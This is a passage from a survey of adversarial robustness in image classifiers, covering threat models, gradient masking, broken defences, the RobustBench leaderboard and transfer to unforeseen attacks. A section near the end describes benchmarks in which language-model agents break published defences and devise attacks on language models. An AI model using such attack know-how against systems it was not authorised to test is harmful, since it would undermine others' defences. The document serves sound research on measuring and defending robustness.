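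over all plans Π that turn one image into the other. A small shift is cheap, while fading a picture towards grey can be expensive because brightness has to travel across it. With a budget of 0.1, enough to move 10% of the brightness by one pixel, an attack reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier from 94.7% to 3%. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy to 76%. But shifting the stripes moves all the brightness by one pixel and costs 1, so even this ball leaves them out.

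The main drawback of Wasserstein distance is that it lacks the fast projection that makes gradient attacks easy under l∞ and l2. For an image with 1,024 pixels, a transport plan has about a million entries, and an exact projection has to optimise over all of them at every step, so Wong and colleagues used an approximation. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) later showed that this approximation kept altered images much closer to the originals than the budget required, which made the attack substantially weaker. The 76% figure is therefore probably too high. Wong's group also found that existing certification methods could not give useful guarantees for Wasserstein balls.

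Rotations and shifts have only three parameters, an angle and two distances, but gradients are unreliable for finding the worst combination because the loss has many local maxima. Engstrom and colleagues found that trying every point on a grid of 775 combinations worked much better than following the gradient. A grid is practical for testing but too slow for training, so they trained on the worst of ten random transformations, which took about six times as long as ordinary training. Their best ImageNet model reached 56% accuracy against the grid, compared with 34% for one trained on random rotations and shifts. This threat model is easy to search, but it covers only the transformations chosen in advance.

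Learned metrics try to cover everything that looks similar. The best known is LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity. It runs two images through a trained network, rescales the network's internal activations, and measures the l2 distance between them. Writing φ(x) for the rescaled activations on image x, the distance is

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂.

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used a limit on LPIPS distance as a threat model. To check this distance against human vision, they showed people two images for a second each, with a short gap, and asked whether they were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers covering seven attacks at three strengths. The share of "different" answers for each attack had a correlation of 0.94 with the attack's average LPIPS distance. This correlation is between averages, so it does not show that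 LPIPS ranks individual pictures equally well. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), however, found in an experiment on just-noticeable changes that pixel norms, Wasserstein distance, SSIM and distances between network activations all failed to match people's judgements. The closest was a pixel norm with p = 3.

Under LPIPS, the best small step no longer has a formula that is quick to compute, and projection is only approximate. Laidlaw and colleagues skipped projection during training to save time, so some training images may have exceeded the allowed distance.

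LPIPS is also a neural network, so it may have adversarial examples of its own. An attacker could look for an image that LPIPS scores as close to the original but that looks different to a person. Laidlaw's group tested two attacks that worked within an LPIPS limit, which gives some reassurance, but those attacks were designed to fool a classifier, not to find visible changes that LPIPS misses. In one version of the group's training method, the classifier's own activations define the distance, so the threat model changes as the classifier learns. Shirian and colleagues accordingly treat a lower LPIPS score as evidence of less measured distortion, not as proof that people cannot see a change.

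A fixed formula such as SSIM avoids this circularity but can also be wrong. Sharif and colleagues swapped the face in a portrait for another actor's, and the result had an SSIM of 0.95 with the original. Adding noise to the original gave a lower score, 0.87, although the image still showed the same person.

With these cautions, learned metrics can indicate how visible changes within the usual l∞ budget are. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) used a budget of 8/255 to attack models that answer questions about photographs, and compared the altered images with the results of two harmless edits. Lower LPIPS and higher SSIM both mean greater similarity.

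| Change to the photograph | Mean LPIPS | Mean SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Attack within 8/255 | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Cropping by two pixels and resizing | 0.074 | 0.696 |
| Near-lossless JPEG recompression | 0.006 | 0.967 |

The attack's average LPIPS is about the same as the crop's and 11 times that of recompression, but the crop is a much larger change than the attack when measured by SSIM. The attack's LPIPS also varied widely between images, reaching 0.385 for the most altered one. Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe the changes as small but say that a minority are visible on close inspection.

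### Making the ball small enough

A defender of norm balls can reply that pixel distance does not have to match perception. Researchers can safely give the original image's label to every image in a ball if the ball is small enough that they all look the same as the original. Robustness within that ball is then necessary, but not sufficient, for robustness to every image that looks the same. Several critics accept that small balls can meet this condition. Engstrom and colleagues agree that images look alike when they are close enough in an lp norm, and Laidlaw and colleagues describe the usual norm balls as nearly contained in the set of changes that people cannot see. The experiments in which perturbations changed the labels people gave mostly used MNIST or budgets well above 8/255.

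The reply does not settle how large the radius should be. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others, so a radius that is safe for one image may be too large for another. Setting a separate radius for each image would require either a person to check it or an automatic measure of similarity, which the norm was supposed to provide.

Training on a ball can also do harm outside it, even when every image in the ball is correctly labeled. When Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network with an l∞ budget of 0.2, its robust accuracy at 0.3 was only 6%. Yet on digits altered within a budget of 0.3 so that their meaning changed, it agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

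## RobustBench and the problem of measuring robustness

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, so a weak attack can make a useless defence look strong. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) noted that more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples already existed, and that it was often unclear which defences improved robustness and which only defeated the usual attacks. They set up a public leaderboard, also called RobustBench, to test every model with the same attacks.

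### Masked gradients

Most white-box attacks follow the gradient of the loss. A defence can therefore stop them by making the gradient useless, without removing any adversarial examples. Researchers call this gradient masking.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) give the simple example of rounding an undefended network's final class scores, for instance to six decimal places. The labels almost never change, so the network is as vulnerable as before. But the rounded scores form tiny flat steps, where the gradient is zero. Projected gradient descent then has no direction to follow and finds no errors, so the network gets a high robustness score. An attacker can still recover the slope by comparing the scores at two points far enough apart to lie on different steps.

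A published defence called k-Winners-Take-All masked gradients on purpose. In each layer, it keeps the k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are among the k largest, which makes the loss jump. The gradient gives only the slope between two jumps, so it poorly predicts the loss slightly further away.

The k-Winners-Take-All paper reported 50.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, at an l∞ budget of 8/255, for a version that also used adversarial training. Its tests included a black-box attack, but the adversarial examples came from a separately trained copy of the network, and such examples often fail on the original. Tramèr and colleagues instead estimated the average slope from 20,000 random points around each image, which smooths out the jumps, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone gives much higher robust accuracy, so adding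 k-Winners-Take-All had made the network less robust.

### Broken defences, 2017–2020

k-Winners-Take-All was one of thirteen defences that Tramèr's group broke in 2020, and by then the pattern was familiar. Carlini and Wagner, who had broken defensive distillation in 2016, got past ten methods of detecting adversarial examples in 2017. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner published *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, which argued that masked gradients are a fundamental flaw and gave attackers a way round them. If one layer of a network has no usable gradient, the attacker runs the network as normal but computes the gradient as if a similar, smooth layer were in its place.

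Researchers responded by testing their defences harder. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences that faced an adaptive attack before publication rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet they broke thirteen defences published at the leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), even though almost all had already been tested with adaptive attacks. They chose the defences to illustrate different strategies, so the sample is not random, but they reported every defence they selected, and most were no more robust than a baseline model. Their attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than the ones the designers had tried.

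One of the thirteen shows that an adaptive test can still fail to expose a defence's weakness. The defence added random noise to each image and rejected the image if its class scores changed too much. Its designers reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks. Existing attacks were easy to catch because they either made the network unusually confident or left the image very close to a boundary between two classes. Tramèr's group picked an ordinary image from another class and altered the input until its scores matched those of that image. The basic version of the defence then caught 17% of attacks. When the group also made the altered images stable under noise, the defence caught none.

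No single attack would have broken all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) pointed to more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis had shown to be ineffective.

### Which models RobustBench admits

Adaptive attacks are impractical for ranking a hundred models if each defence needs its own expert. Earlier attempts to compare defences had run into this and other problems. The RobustML website collected robustness claims and relied on outsiders to test them, but they seldom did. The DEEPSEC platform averaged a model's accuracy over several attacks, which can overstate its robustness. If one attack fools the model on half of the images and another fools it on the other half, the average accuracy is 50%, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on every image.

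Croce and colleagues chose to admit only models on which automatic attacks usually work. They set three conditions:

- The gradient with respect to the input must not be zero in general. This rules out models that round their inputs to a few levels. An attacker can substitute a smooth function for the rounding, but has to find a suitable one for each defence.
- The model must give the same output whenever it receives the same image. Randomness makes gradients noisy, which weakens standard attacks. It also means that robust accuracy needs a new definition, because an image may be classified correctly on one run and wrongly on the next.
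- The model must not solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies an image, because computing gradients through such a loop is very difficult or very expensive.

Another of the thirteen broken defences was randomised and misclassified the same unaltered MNIST digit on about 5% to 10% of runs, so an attacker could succeed just by submitting the digit repeatedly.

Croce and colleagues argue that defences outside these rules often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. The RobustBench project page exempts defences with provable guarantees, such as randomized smoothing, from this criticism. But the leaderboard does not rank models by certificates, because certificates often greatly underestimate robustness.

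Entrants must publish a paper and share their network's weights, and the RobustBench team then runs the evaluation itself. The main leaderboards cover four combinations of dataset and norm. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The 2026 figures come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a study of how much clean accuracy robust models lose.

| Dataset and budget | Models in the RobustBench paper | Models in 2026 | Mean clean accuracy, 2026 | Mean robust accuracy, 2026 |
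|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l∞ of 8/255 | 63 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 of 0.5 | 18 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-100, l∞ of 8/255 | 14 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet, l∞ of 4/255 | 6 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% |

Separate leaderboards measure accuracy on images with common corruptions, which can occur without an attacker. They report the average over corruption types and severity levels rather than the worst case.

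### The four attacks in AutoAttack

RobustBench scores models with AutoAttack, a program that Croce and Hein released in 2020. It runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break:

1. The first is projected gradient descent on cross-entropy, the loss that networks usually train on. The program adjusts the size of the steps itself, so a careless tester cannot weaken the attack by choosing badly.
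2. The second is the same search with a different loss, a ratio of differences between class scores. If a designer multiplies every score by 100, the labels stay the same, but a lead of 2 over the next class becomes a lead of 200. The next class's probability is then about 10^−87, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero, along with the gradient of cross-entropy. The ratio is unaffected.
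3. The third, called FAB, looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label, instead of the highest loss within the budget.
4. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that help, so masking the gradient does not stop it.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB on the grounds that it is much less effective than the other attacks and poses no threat to the models tested.

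AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracies than the original papers reported for almost all the models that Croce and colleagues tested. Four of the 98 CIFAR-10 entries at 8/255, all from 2019 or 2020, have robust accuracies below 2%.

### Doubtful scores and outside attacks

When an attack that doesn't use gradients does better than attacks that do, the gradients are probably masked. After the gradient attacks had run on a k-Winners-Take-All network, Square Attack, which is gradient-free, lowered accuracy by more than ten further percentage points. AutoAttack's final accuracy figure was 18.50%, far below the 52.4% that the network's designers had reported. Even that was too high, since running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one lowered it to 7.40%. Because of this case, AutoAttack now gives a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient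 attacks have finished.

RobustBench also accepts adaptive attacks from outsiders. Its leaderboard lists each AutoAttack score next to the lowest accuracy that any known attack has reached. The two figures are usually the same or almost the same. Three large differences come from papers that added a component to a leading network. One paper added a block designed to return disturbed internal values to a stable point. The other two used MeanSparse, which removes small variations in a network's internal values.

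| Component | Original network | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilising block (2021) | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse on a 2023 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse on a 2024 network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |

In each case, AutoAttack showed a gain of 1 to 5 points, but a better attack showed a loss. All three models met the entry rules, so the rules do not guarantee that an automatic score is right. When a small gain comes from a new component rather than from better training, an AutoAttack score alone is weak evidence. Bunzel's 2026 study still uses the higher figure for the second MeanSparse model, 75.28%, and names it the most robust CIFAR-10 entry.

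### From 44% to 74%

The best-known leaderboard is for CIFAR-10 with an l∞ budget of 8/255. Its earliest entry is the adversarially trained network from Mądry's group, now at 44.04%. The table gives the main steps from there to the current leader. A WideResNet is a type of convolutional network, and the two numbers after its name give its depth and width.

| Year published | Robust accuracy | Network | Images beyond the CIFAR-10 training set |
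|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | WideResNet-34-10 | None |
| 2019 | 59.53% | WideResNet-28-10 | Extra real images |
| 2020 | 65.87% | WideResNet-70-16 | Extra real images |
| 2021 | 66.56% | WideResNet-70-16 | Extra real images |
| 2023 | 70.69% | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic images |
| 2024 | 73.71% | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic images |

Better training methods account for part of the rise. By 2022, another WideResNet-34-10 with no additional images reached 58.04%, 14 points above the 2018 network. Additional images and larger networks also helped. In one 2020 paper, a WideResNet-70-16 scored 65.87% with additional real images and 57.14% without them. In a 2021 paper that trained three networks with the same 100 million synthetic images, robust accuracy rose from 58.50% for the smallest to 66.10% for the largest.

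The synthetic images come from diffusion models, programs that learn to generate new pictures like those in a dataset. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues trained the same network on different mixtures of real and synthetic images and tested it with 40 steps of projected gradient descent. The network scored 56.9% when trained only on real images and 73.8% when 90% of the images were synthetic.

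None of the 98 entries is newer than 2024. The 73.71% network was still first when *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* listed the rankings in June 2026. In 2025, Wu's group reported a higher AutoAttack score of 74.97% for a large vision transformer trained for 10,000 passes, but the leaderboard does not include it. By either figure, a small change that people would usually not notice defeats the best classifiers on about a quarter of these tiny pictures.

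### A possible ceiling near 90%

The leading network comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They wanted to know whether more computing power would solve the problem. They trained WideResNets with between 6 million and 316 million weights on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images, and varied the quality of the images. They then fitted formulas to the results. For synthetic images as good as real ones, the main formula is

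loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and the loss approaches E. Bartoldson and colleagues converted this limit into a robust accuracy of about 90%.

The formulas also suggested that earlier leaders had trained networks that were too large on too few images. Using the formulas, the group trained a network with 79 million weights that scored 71.59%. The previous record-holder they compared it with had 267 million weights, scored 70.69% and took the same computation to train.

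Getting close to the limit would take far more computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of the time. Their own best network took a little over 10^21. The estimate is very uncertain because it extrapolates across nine orders of magnitude. It also assumes that training methods do not improve, although better methods had already added 14 points on the same network design.

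A limit below 100% could mean that some of the altered test images no longer match their labels. To check, three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 altered images that the best network had misclassified. The people's accuracy on these was 25% lower than on the unaltered versions. If they had labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy over the whole test set would have been 90.46%, close to the limit that the formulas predict.

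The team counted an altered picture as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one labeller did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 pictures were invalid. In 39% of those, most labellers chose the same wrong class as the network. One altered horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse to them. Without the invalid pictures, the network's score rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%.

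This is the most direct evidence that the usual CIFAR-10 budget is too large for some pictures. RobustBench takes its budgets from earlier work, on the premise that the true label should stay the same throughout the ball. The MNIST experiments had shown that the label can change at a budget of 0.3, but the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is only about a tenth of that. Bartoldson's group also cites earlier findings that attacks on robust networks are more likely to fool people than attacks on ordinary ones, so pictures with wrong labels may become more common as classifiers improve.

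The study was small, and its three human labellers had helped design it. The match between the two 90% figures may also be partly coincidence. People make some mistakes on the unaltered pictures, which are only 32 pixels wide, and the attack was designed to fool the network. One designed to fool people might have lowered their score further.

Removing the invalid pictures narrows the gap between networks and people but still leaves 17 points. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, found a large difference without using altered test images. They started from random noise and changed it until a network was more than 90% confident that it belonged to a given class. They collected many such images and estimated the number of independent directions in which the images varied. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the estimate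 was about 3,060 of a possible 3,072, compared with 10 to 20 for real photographs of one class. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower estimates, but even the most robust were far above the figure for photographs.

### What a standard score settled, and what it fixed in place

RobustBench settled several questions that separate papers had left open. It showed that many published figures were too high, that the best defences were all forms of adversarial training, and that robust and clean accuracy could rise together. Clean accuracy rose from 87.14% for the 2018 network to 93.68% for the 2024 leader. Anyone who doubts a score can download most of the leading networks and try another attack.

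The leaderboard reports clean accuracy but ranks models by robust accuracy, and Bunzel argues that papers on robustness rarely show how much a defence lowers clean accuracy. The size of the drop depends on which ordinary classifier the leader is compared with. The network that RobustBench lists for reference has a clean accuracy of 94.78%, only 1.1 points above the leader. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers reach 99.5%, 5.8 points above it. By the break-even formula used earlier for logit pairing, the leader makes fewer mistakes than the reference network if attacks make up more than 1.5% of inputs. Against the best ordinary classifiers, the threshold is 7.3%, assuming that attacks always succeed against them.

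Each leaderboard also fixes one norm and one budget, so it shows a model's robust accuracy at only one value of ε. Better accuracy at 4/255 or 16/255 does not raise a model's rank. Croce and colleagues hoped to add l1, l0 and combined norms, but the norm-based leaderboards that Bunzel found in 2026 still covered only l∞ and l2. *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes an automatic testing tool, argues that scores for a single norm hide worst-case failures. The tool screens each model for masked gradients, then attacks it at five budgets for l∞, five for l2 and four for l1.

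The most popular leaderboard, CIFAR-10 at 8/255, uses very small images. It has more than three times as many entries as the ImageNet leaderboard, partly because adversarial training takes so much computation on larger images. Bartoldson and colleagues warn that nobody knows how far their findings, including the share of invalid images, apply to larger images.

Ranking models by their accuracy under attack also gives little credit for proven robustness. The model in 92nd place has a robust accuracy of 32.64% and a certified accuracy of 32.24%, so its worst-case accuracy is known to within half a point. The leading model has a robust accuracy of 73.71% but no such guarantee, so a better attack could lower that figure by any amount. The certified model is much less useful in practice, with a clean accuracy of 44.73%.

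The entry rules may have influenced research more than any of these choices. They exclude random defences and those with an optimisation loop, and also detectors that refuse to classify suspicious images, since every entry must return class scores. The finding that adversarial training works best therefore applies only to the kinds of model that RobustBench admits. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the rules could bias the leaderboard, but argue that a reliable score matters more than openness to every defence. They say they will relax the rules when someone finds a reliable standard test for the excluded kinds. The record of broken defences supports their position, since several of the thirteen relied on randomness or extra detection steps.

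Croce and colleagues have a similar reply to the worry that designers will tailor defences to AutoAttack. They regard automatic and adaptive attacks as complementary, and publish the lower of the two scores. This worked for the three models with added components, but it relies on someone attacking each entry adaptively. Croce and colleagues also say that a good score does not guarantee safety in a real system, because small norm-limited changes may not represent realistic attacks.

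### AI agents that break defences

AI agents may be able to take over some of this work. AutoAdvExBench tests whether a language model can break a defence without human help. The agent receives the defence's code, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet or 0.3 for MNIST. It must return altered images within that budget, and it succeeds if the defence's accuracy on these images is less than half its clean accuracy.

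To build the test, Carlini, Rando and colleagues searched more than 600,000 papers and picked 211 with varied defences and public code. Most of the code would not run even after a few hours of work. They ended up with 51 implementations from 46 papers and added 24 simplified defences from a course for people learning to attack models.

In the first version of the study, from March 2025, the agent broke up to 75% of the course exercises but at most 21% of the real defences. In the final version, from July, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that several agents together broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real defences. Claude Opus 4, the best single model on the real defences, broke 30% of them. Newer models are much more capable, so agents can probably break more now. *Claudini* (March 2026) reported that AI agents had devised attacks on language models that beat more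 than 30 existing methods.

In the first version, the agents mostly failed before they could search for adversarial examples. The best agent on real defences got 31 of the 51 to run in the required form, obtained usable gradients for 22 of those, and broke 11. Of its 40 failures, 29 came before it could launch a gradient attack. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that version did not have.

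These results weaken the 2020 conclusion that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. They also suggest that RobustBench could relax its entry rules by having an agent design a separate attack for each defence. But an agent's failure would be weak evidence of robustness unless it had at least got the code running and found a usable gradient.

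## Whether robustness inside the ball carries over to other attacks

Between 2018 and 2024, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 leaderboard rose from 44% to 74%. Gilmer and colleagues described the norm ball as a toy problem whose solutions researchers hoped would carry over to other problems. Researchers can test that hope by training a network against one kind of change and attacking it with another.

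### From one norm to another

An early test used the MNIST network that Mądry's group had trained with an l∞ budget of 0.3. In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Sharma and Chen (2017) dropped the budget and used an attack that keeps a mixture of the l1 and l2 sizes of the change small. The l1 term favours large changes to a few pixels over small changes to many. They designed their images to fool three undefended networks, then tested them on the defended one.

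At its best setting, the attack made the defended network give a randomly chosen wrong label for 98.5% of 1,000 digits. Projected gradient descent reached at most 68.5%, even with a larger l∞ budget of 0.6. Sharma and Chen judged by eye that their changes were hardly noticeable, but the average l2 length was 7.7, far more than the distance of 2.83 between the closest MNIST digits with different labels. Some of the altered images may therefore no longer show the original digit. A weaker setting gives better evidence, because changes with an average l2 length of only 2.6 made the network give some wrong label for 39.9% of digits.

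Sharma and Chen also retrained the network with a larger l∞ budget. At 0.4, its accuracy on unaltered digits fell to 11.35%, the accuracy it would get by labeling every digit a 1.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019) compared several norms at fixed budgets in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. The MNIST budgets were 0.3 for l∞, 10 for l1 and 2 for l2. The CIFAR-10 budgets were 4/255 for l∞ and about 7.8 for l1.

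| Dataset | Trained against | Unaltered images | l∞ attacks | l1 attacks | l2 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Nothing | 99.4% | 0% | 12.4% | 8.5% |
| MNIST | l∞ | 99.1% | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| MNIST | l1 | 98.9% | 0% | 78.5% | 50.6% |
| MNIST | All three | 97.2% | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Nothing | 95.7% | 0% | 0% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | l∞ | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | l1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | – |
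| CIFAR-10 | Both | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | – |

On MNIST, l∞ training gave no protection against l1 attacks. Tramèr and Boneh traced this to the network's first layer, which had learned to ignore pixel values below about 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are black, so an l∞ attacker, who can change each pixel by at most 0.3, can't make them bright enough to have much effect, but an l1 attacker can push a few pixels well past 0.3.

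The same mechanism also masks gradients. Raising a black pixel slightly barely changes the output, so an attacker who follows the gradient cannot tell which pixels to brighten. At the l2 budget, the l∞-trained network kept 78.1% accuracy against projected gradient descent but only 14.0% against an attack that used no gradients.

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that some problems force a choice between norms. In their example, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature usually equals y, and many weak features are noisy numbers whose means are small but have the same sign as y. A small l∞ change can flip the sign of all those means, and an l1 change of 2 can flip the strong feature. Either attack leaves the strong and weak features in conflict.

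Let a be the probability that a classifier answers +1 when the strong feature suggests +1 and the weak ones suggest −1, and let b be the probability that it answers +1 in the opposite case. Then

accuracy under the l∞ attack = (1 + a − b)/2

accuracy under the l1 attack = (1 + b − a)/2.

The two always add up to 1, so no classifier can average more than 50% accuracy, which is no better than guessing. The limit is looser on real images. The CIFAR-10 network trained on both kinds of attack kept 61.1% accuracy against an attacker who could choose the worse of the two for each image, still below the 66.2% estimated to be possible from separate networks.

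*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) cautions that these accuracies might fall if the attacks were restarted from several random points. But Tramèr and Boneh report 20 restarts for their gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST.

Rotations and shifts gave a similar result. The l∞-trained CIFAR-10 network scored about 9% against the worst rotation and shift, compared with 5.9% for the undefended network. Training on rotations and shifts raised this to about 83% but gave no robustness to l∞ attacks. Adversarial training therefore worked against a new type of attack when the designers knew to expect it, but the robustness from l∞ training carried over very little. A network trained on both threats scored 65.7% when the attacker had to choose between them, but 56.0% when the attacker could combine a smaller rotation with fainter noise.

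### Attacks that the designers did not expect

Developers often can't know which attack they will face. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019) announced a way to score networks against attacks they weren't trained on. The research paper of the same name, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), now describes a benchmark called ImageNet-UA. The benchmark includes 19 attacks, 18 of them new. Its main score is the average accuracy against eight of these, which entrants may not train on.

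Each attack has numerical settings that control how it distorts the image. The snow attack, for example, draws snowflakes over the photograph and adjusts the brightness of each one. Others warp the image, overlay wood-like rings or coloured polygons, or make parts of it blocky. The attacker uses projected gradient descent to find the most damaging settings within an lp limit. ImageNet-UA thus keeps the fast search that made norm balls convenient but applies the norm to the settings instead of the pixels.

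This works only if the distortions leave the content intact. Kaufmann and colleagues had four people label each image in a sample and took the majority answer, which was correct for 95.4% of unaltered images and 91.2% of attacked ones. Accuracy was lowest, at 80.2%, for an attack that imitates a glitching screen, and people called 16% of those images corrupted or ambiguous.

The table compares several networks. ResNet-50 is an older convolutional network, ConvNeXt is a newer one, and DINOv2 is a large vision transformer that researchers trained on unlabeled images and then adapted to ImageNet.

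| Network | Training | Unaltered images | l∞ attack, 4/255 | ImageNet-UA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 76.1% | 0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50 | l∞, 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50 | l2, 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-base | l∞, 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | Ordinary, extra images | 87.3% | 0% | 19.2% |
| DINOv2, large | Pretraining without labels | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

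Norm-based training helped ResNet-50 against attacks not used in training, but most of the robustness did not carry over. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend l2 training as the stronger baseline because it averaged 13.9% across eight attacks, compared with 10.0% for l∞ training. All of that advantage comes from one attack, which alters the compressed form of a JPEG image. The l2-trained network scored 39.7% on it and the l∞-trained network 6.9%. On the other seven attacks, the l2-trained network averaged 10.2% and the l∞-trained network 10.4%.

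The average also hides how easily an attacker could succeed by choosing the right distortion. Coloured polygons alone reduced the l2-trained ResNet-50 to 0.3% accuracy and the l∞-trained one to 0.7%. Critics objected to DEEPSEC's average over attacks for the same reason.

Ordinary progress in computer vision improved robustness outside the ball at least as much as adversarial training did on an older network. ConvNeXt-V2-large had no robustness to l∞ attacks, yet scored almost twice as well on ImageNet-UA as the l∞-trained ResNet-50. A network can therefore have some robustness outside the ball without having any inside it. Among adversarially trained networks, however, Kaufmann and colleagues found that those with better lp robustness tended to have better ImageNet-UA scores.

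DINOv2's first place is less certain. When Kaufmann's group replaced projected gradient descent with two stronger attacks from AutoAttack, DINOv2's l∞ accuracy fell from 15.3% to zero, while the l∞-trained ResNet-50's fell only from 38.9% to 33.8%. The ImageNet-UA score also relies on projected gradient descent, so DINOv2's score of 27.7% may also be too high.

Several methods improved on norm-based training alone. On a CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, adding PixMix, which mixes other patterns into the training pictures, raised an l∞-trained network's score from 41.4% to 47.4% and its clean accuracy from 84.3% to 87.1%. A method that learns to generate varied noise for training scored 51.1%, compared with 39.8% for an l∞-trained network. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, a network trained with perceptual adversarial training, which Laidlaw's group built on learned image distances, scored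 26.2%, only slightly better than the 25.0% from l2 training. Adding a penalty for variation in the network's internal features raised its score to 29.5%.

Some of the progress on RobustBench also carried over to other attacks. Training on synthetic images had helped networks rank higher on RobustBench, and an l∞-trained network that used 50 million of them scored 51.5% on the CIFAR-10 version of ImageNet-UA, ten points more than one trained without them. The comparison is imperfect because the network with synthetic images was trained with a budget of 4/255 and the other with 8/255.

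### Fog, blur and stickers

CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C are test sets of ordinary images altered by common corruptions such as fog, blur and camera noise. Croce and colleagues found that robust networks, especially those trained with l2, tended to be significantly more accurate than an ordinary network on CIFAR-10-C. On ImageNet-C, Kaufmann's group found that robust networks did worse than an ordinary one. The error score was 76.7 for an ordinary ResNet-50, 85.1 for an l∞-trained one, 89.0 for an l2-trained one and 61.1 for one trained on heavily varied images.

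The two results may differ because of clean accuracy. Kaufmann and colleagues also ran their own distortions at random settings instead of the most damaging ones. The ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 55.2%, a loss of 20.9 points, while the l2-trained network's fell from 56.1% to 43.2%, a loss of 12.9. The l2-trained network lost less accuracy but was still less accurate on the distorted images, because it started 20 points lower. On CIFAR-10, robust training lowers clean accuracy much less. The best l2-trained network in the RobustBench paper was even slightly more accurate on unaltered images than the ordinary reference network, with 95.7% against 94.8%.

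Croce and colleagues also tested whether networks could detect images from an unrelated dataset. Networks trained with l∞ were worse at this than ordinary networks, while l2-trained networks were about the same. Most of the robust networks were also underconfident. For l∞-trained networks, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 21 percentage points, compared with 4 for the ordinary network. Simple rescaling of the outputs removed much of this difference.

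Physical patches, such as a printed sticker on an object, are even further from the norm ball. A patch covering 5% of a 224 × 224 picture can have an l2 length of up to about 87, more than 17 times the budget of the l2-trained ResNet-50 in the table, so robust accuracy inside the ball does not guarantee robustness to patches. The attack in Kaufmann's collection most similar to a patch draws grey prison bars across the picture and changes only the pixels inside them, but it is one of the 11 that do not count towards the ImageNet-UA score. Croce and colleagues named patches as a possible subject for a future leaderboard.

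### Benefits beyond security

Training against small input changes has side effects that some researchers value more than the robustness itself. In an ordinary network, the loss gradient with respect to the input usually looks like random speckle when displayed as an image. In an adversarially trained network, it more often follows the edges and shapes of the object, which gives people a better idea of what the network responds to. This is probably because the training penalises the network for relying on faint patterns spread over many pixels, so it relies more on larger features.

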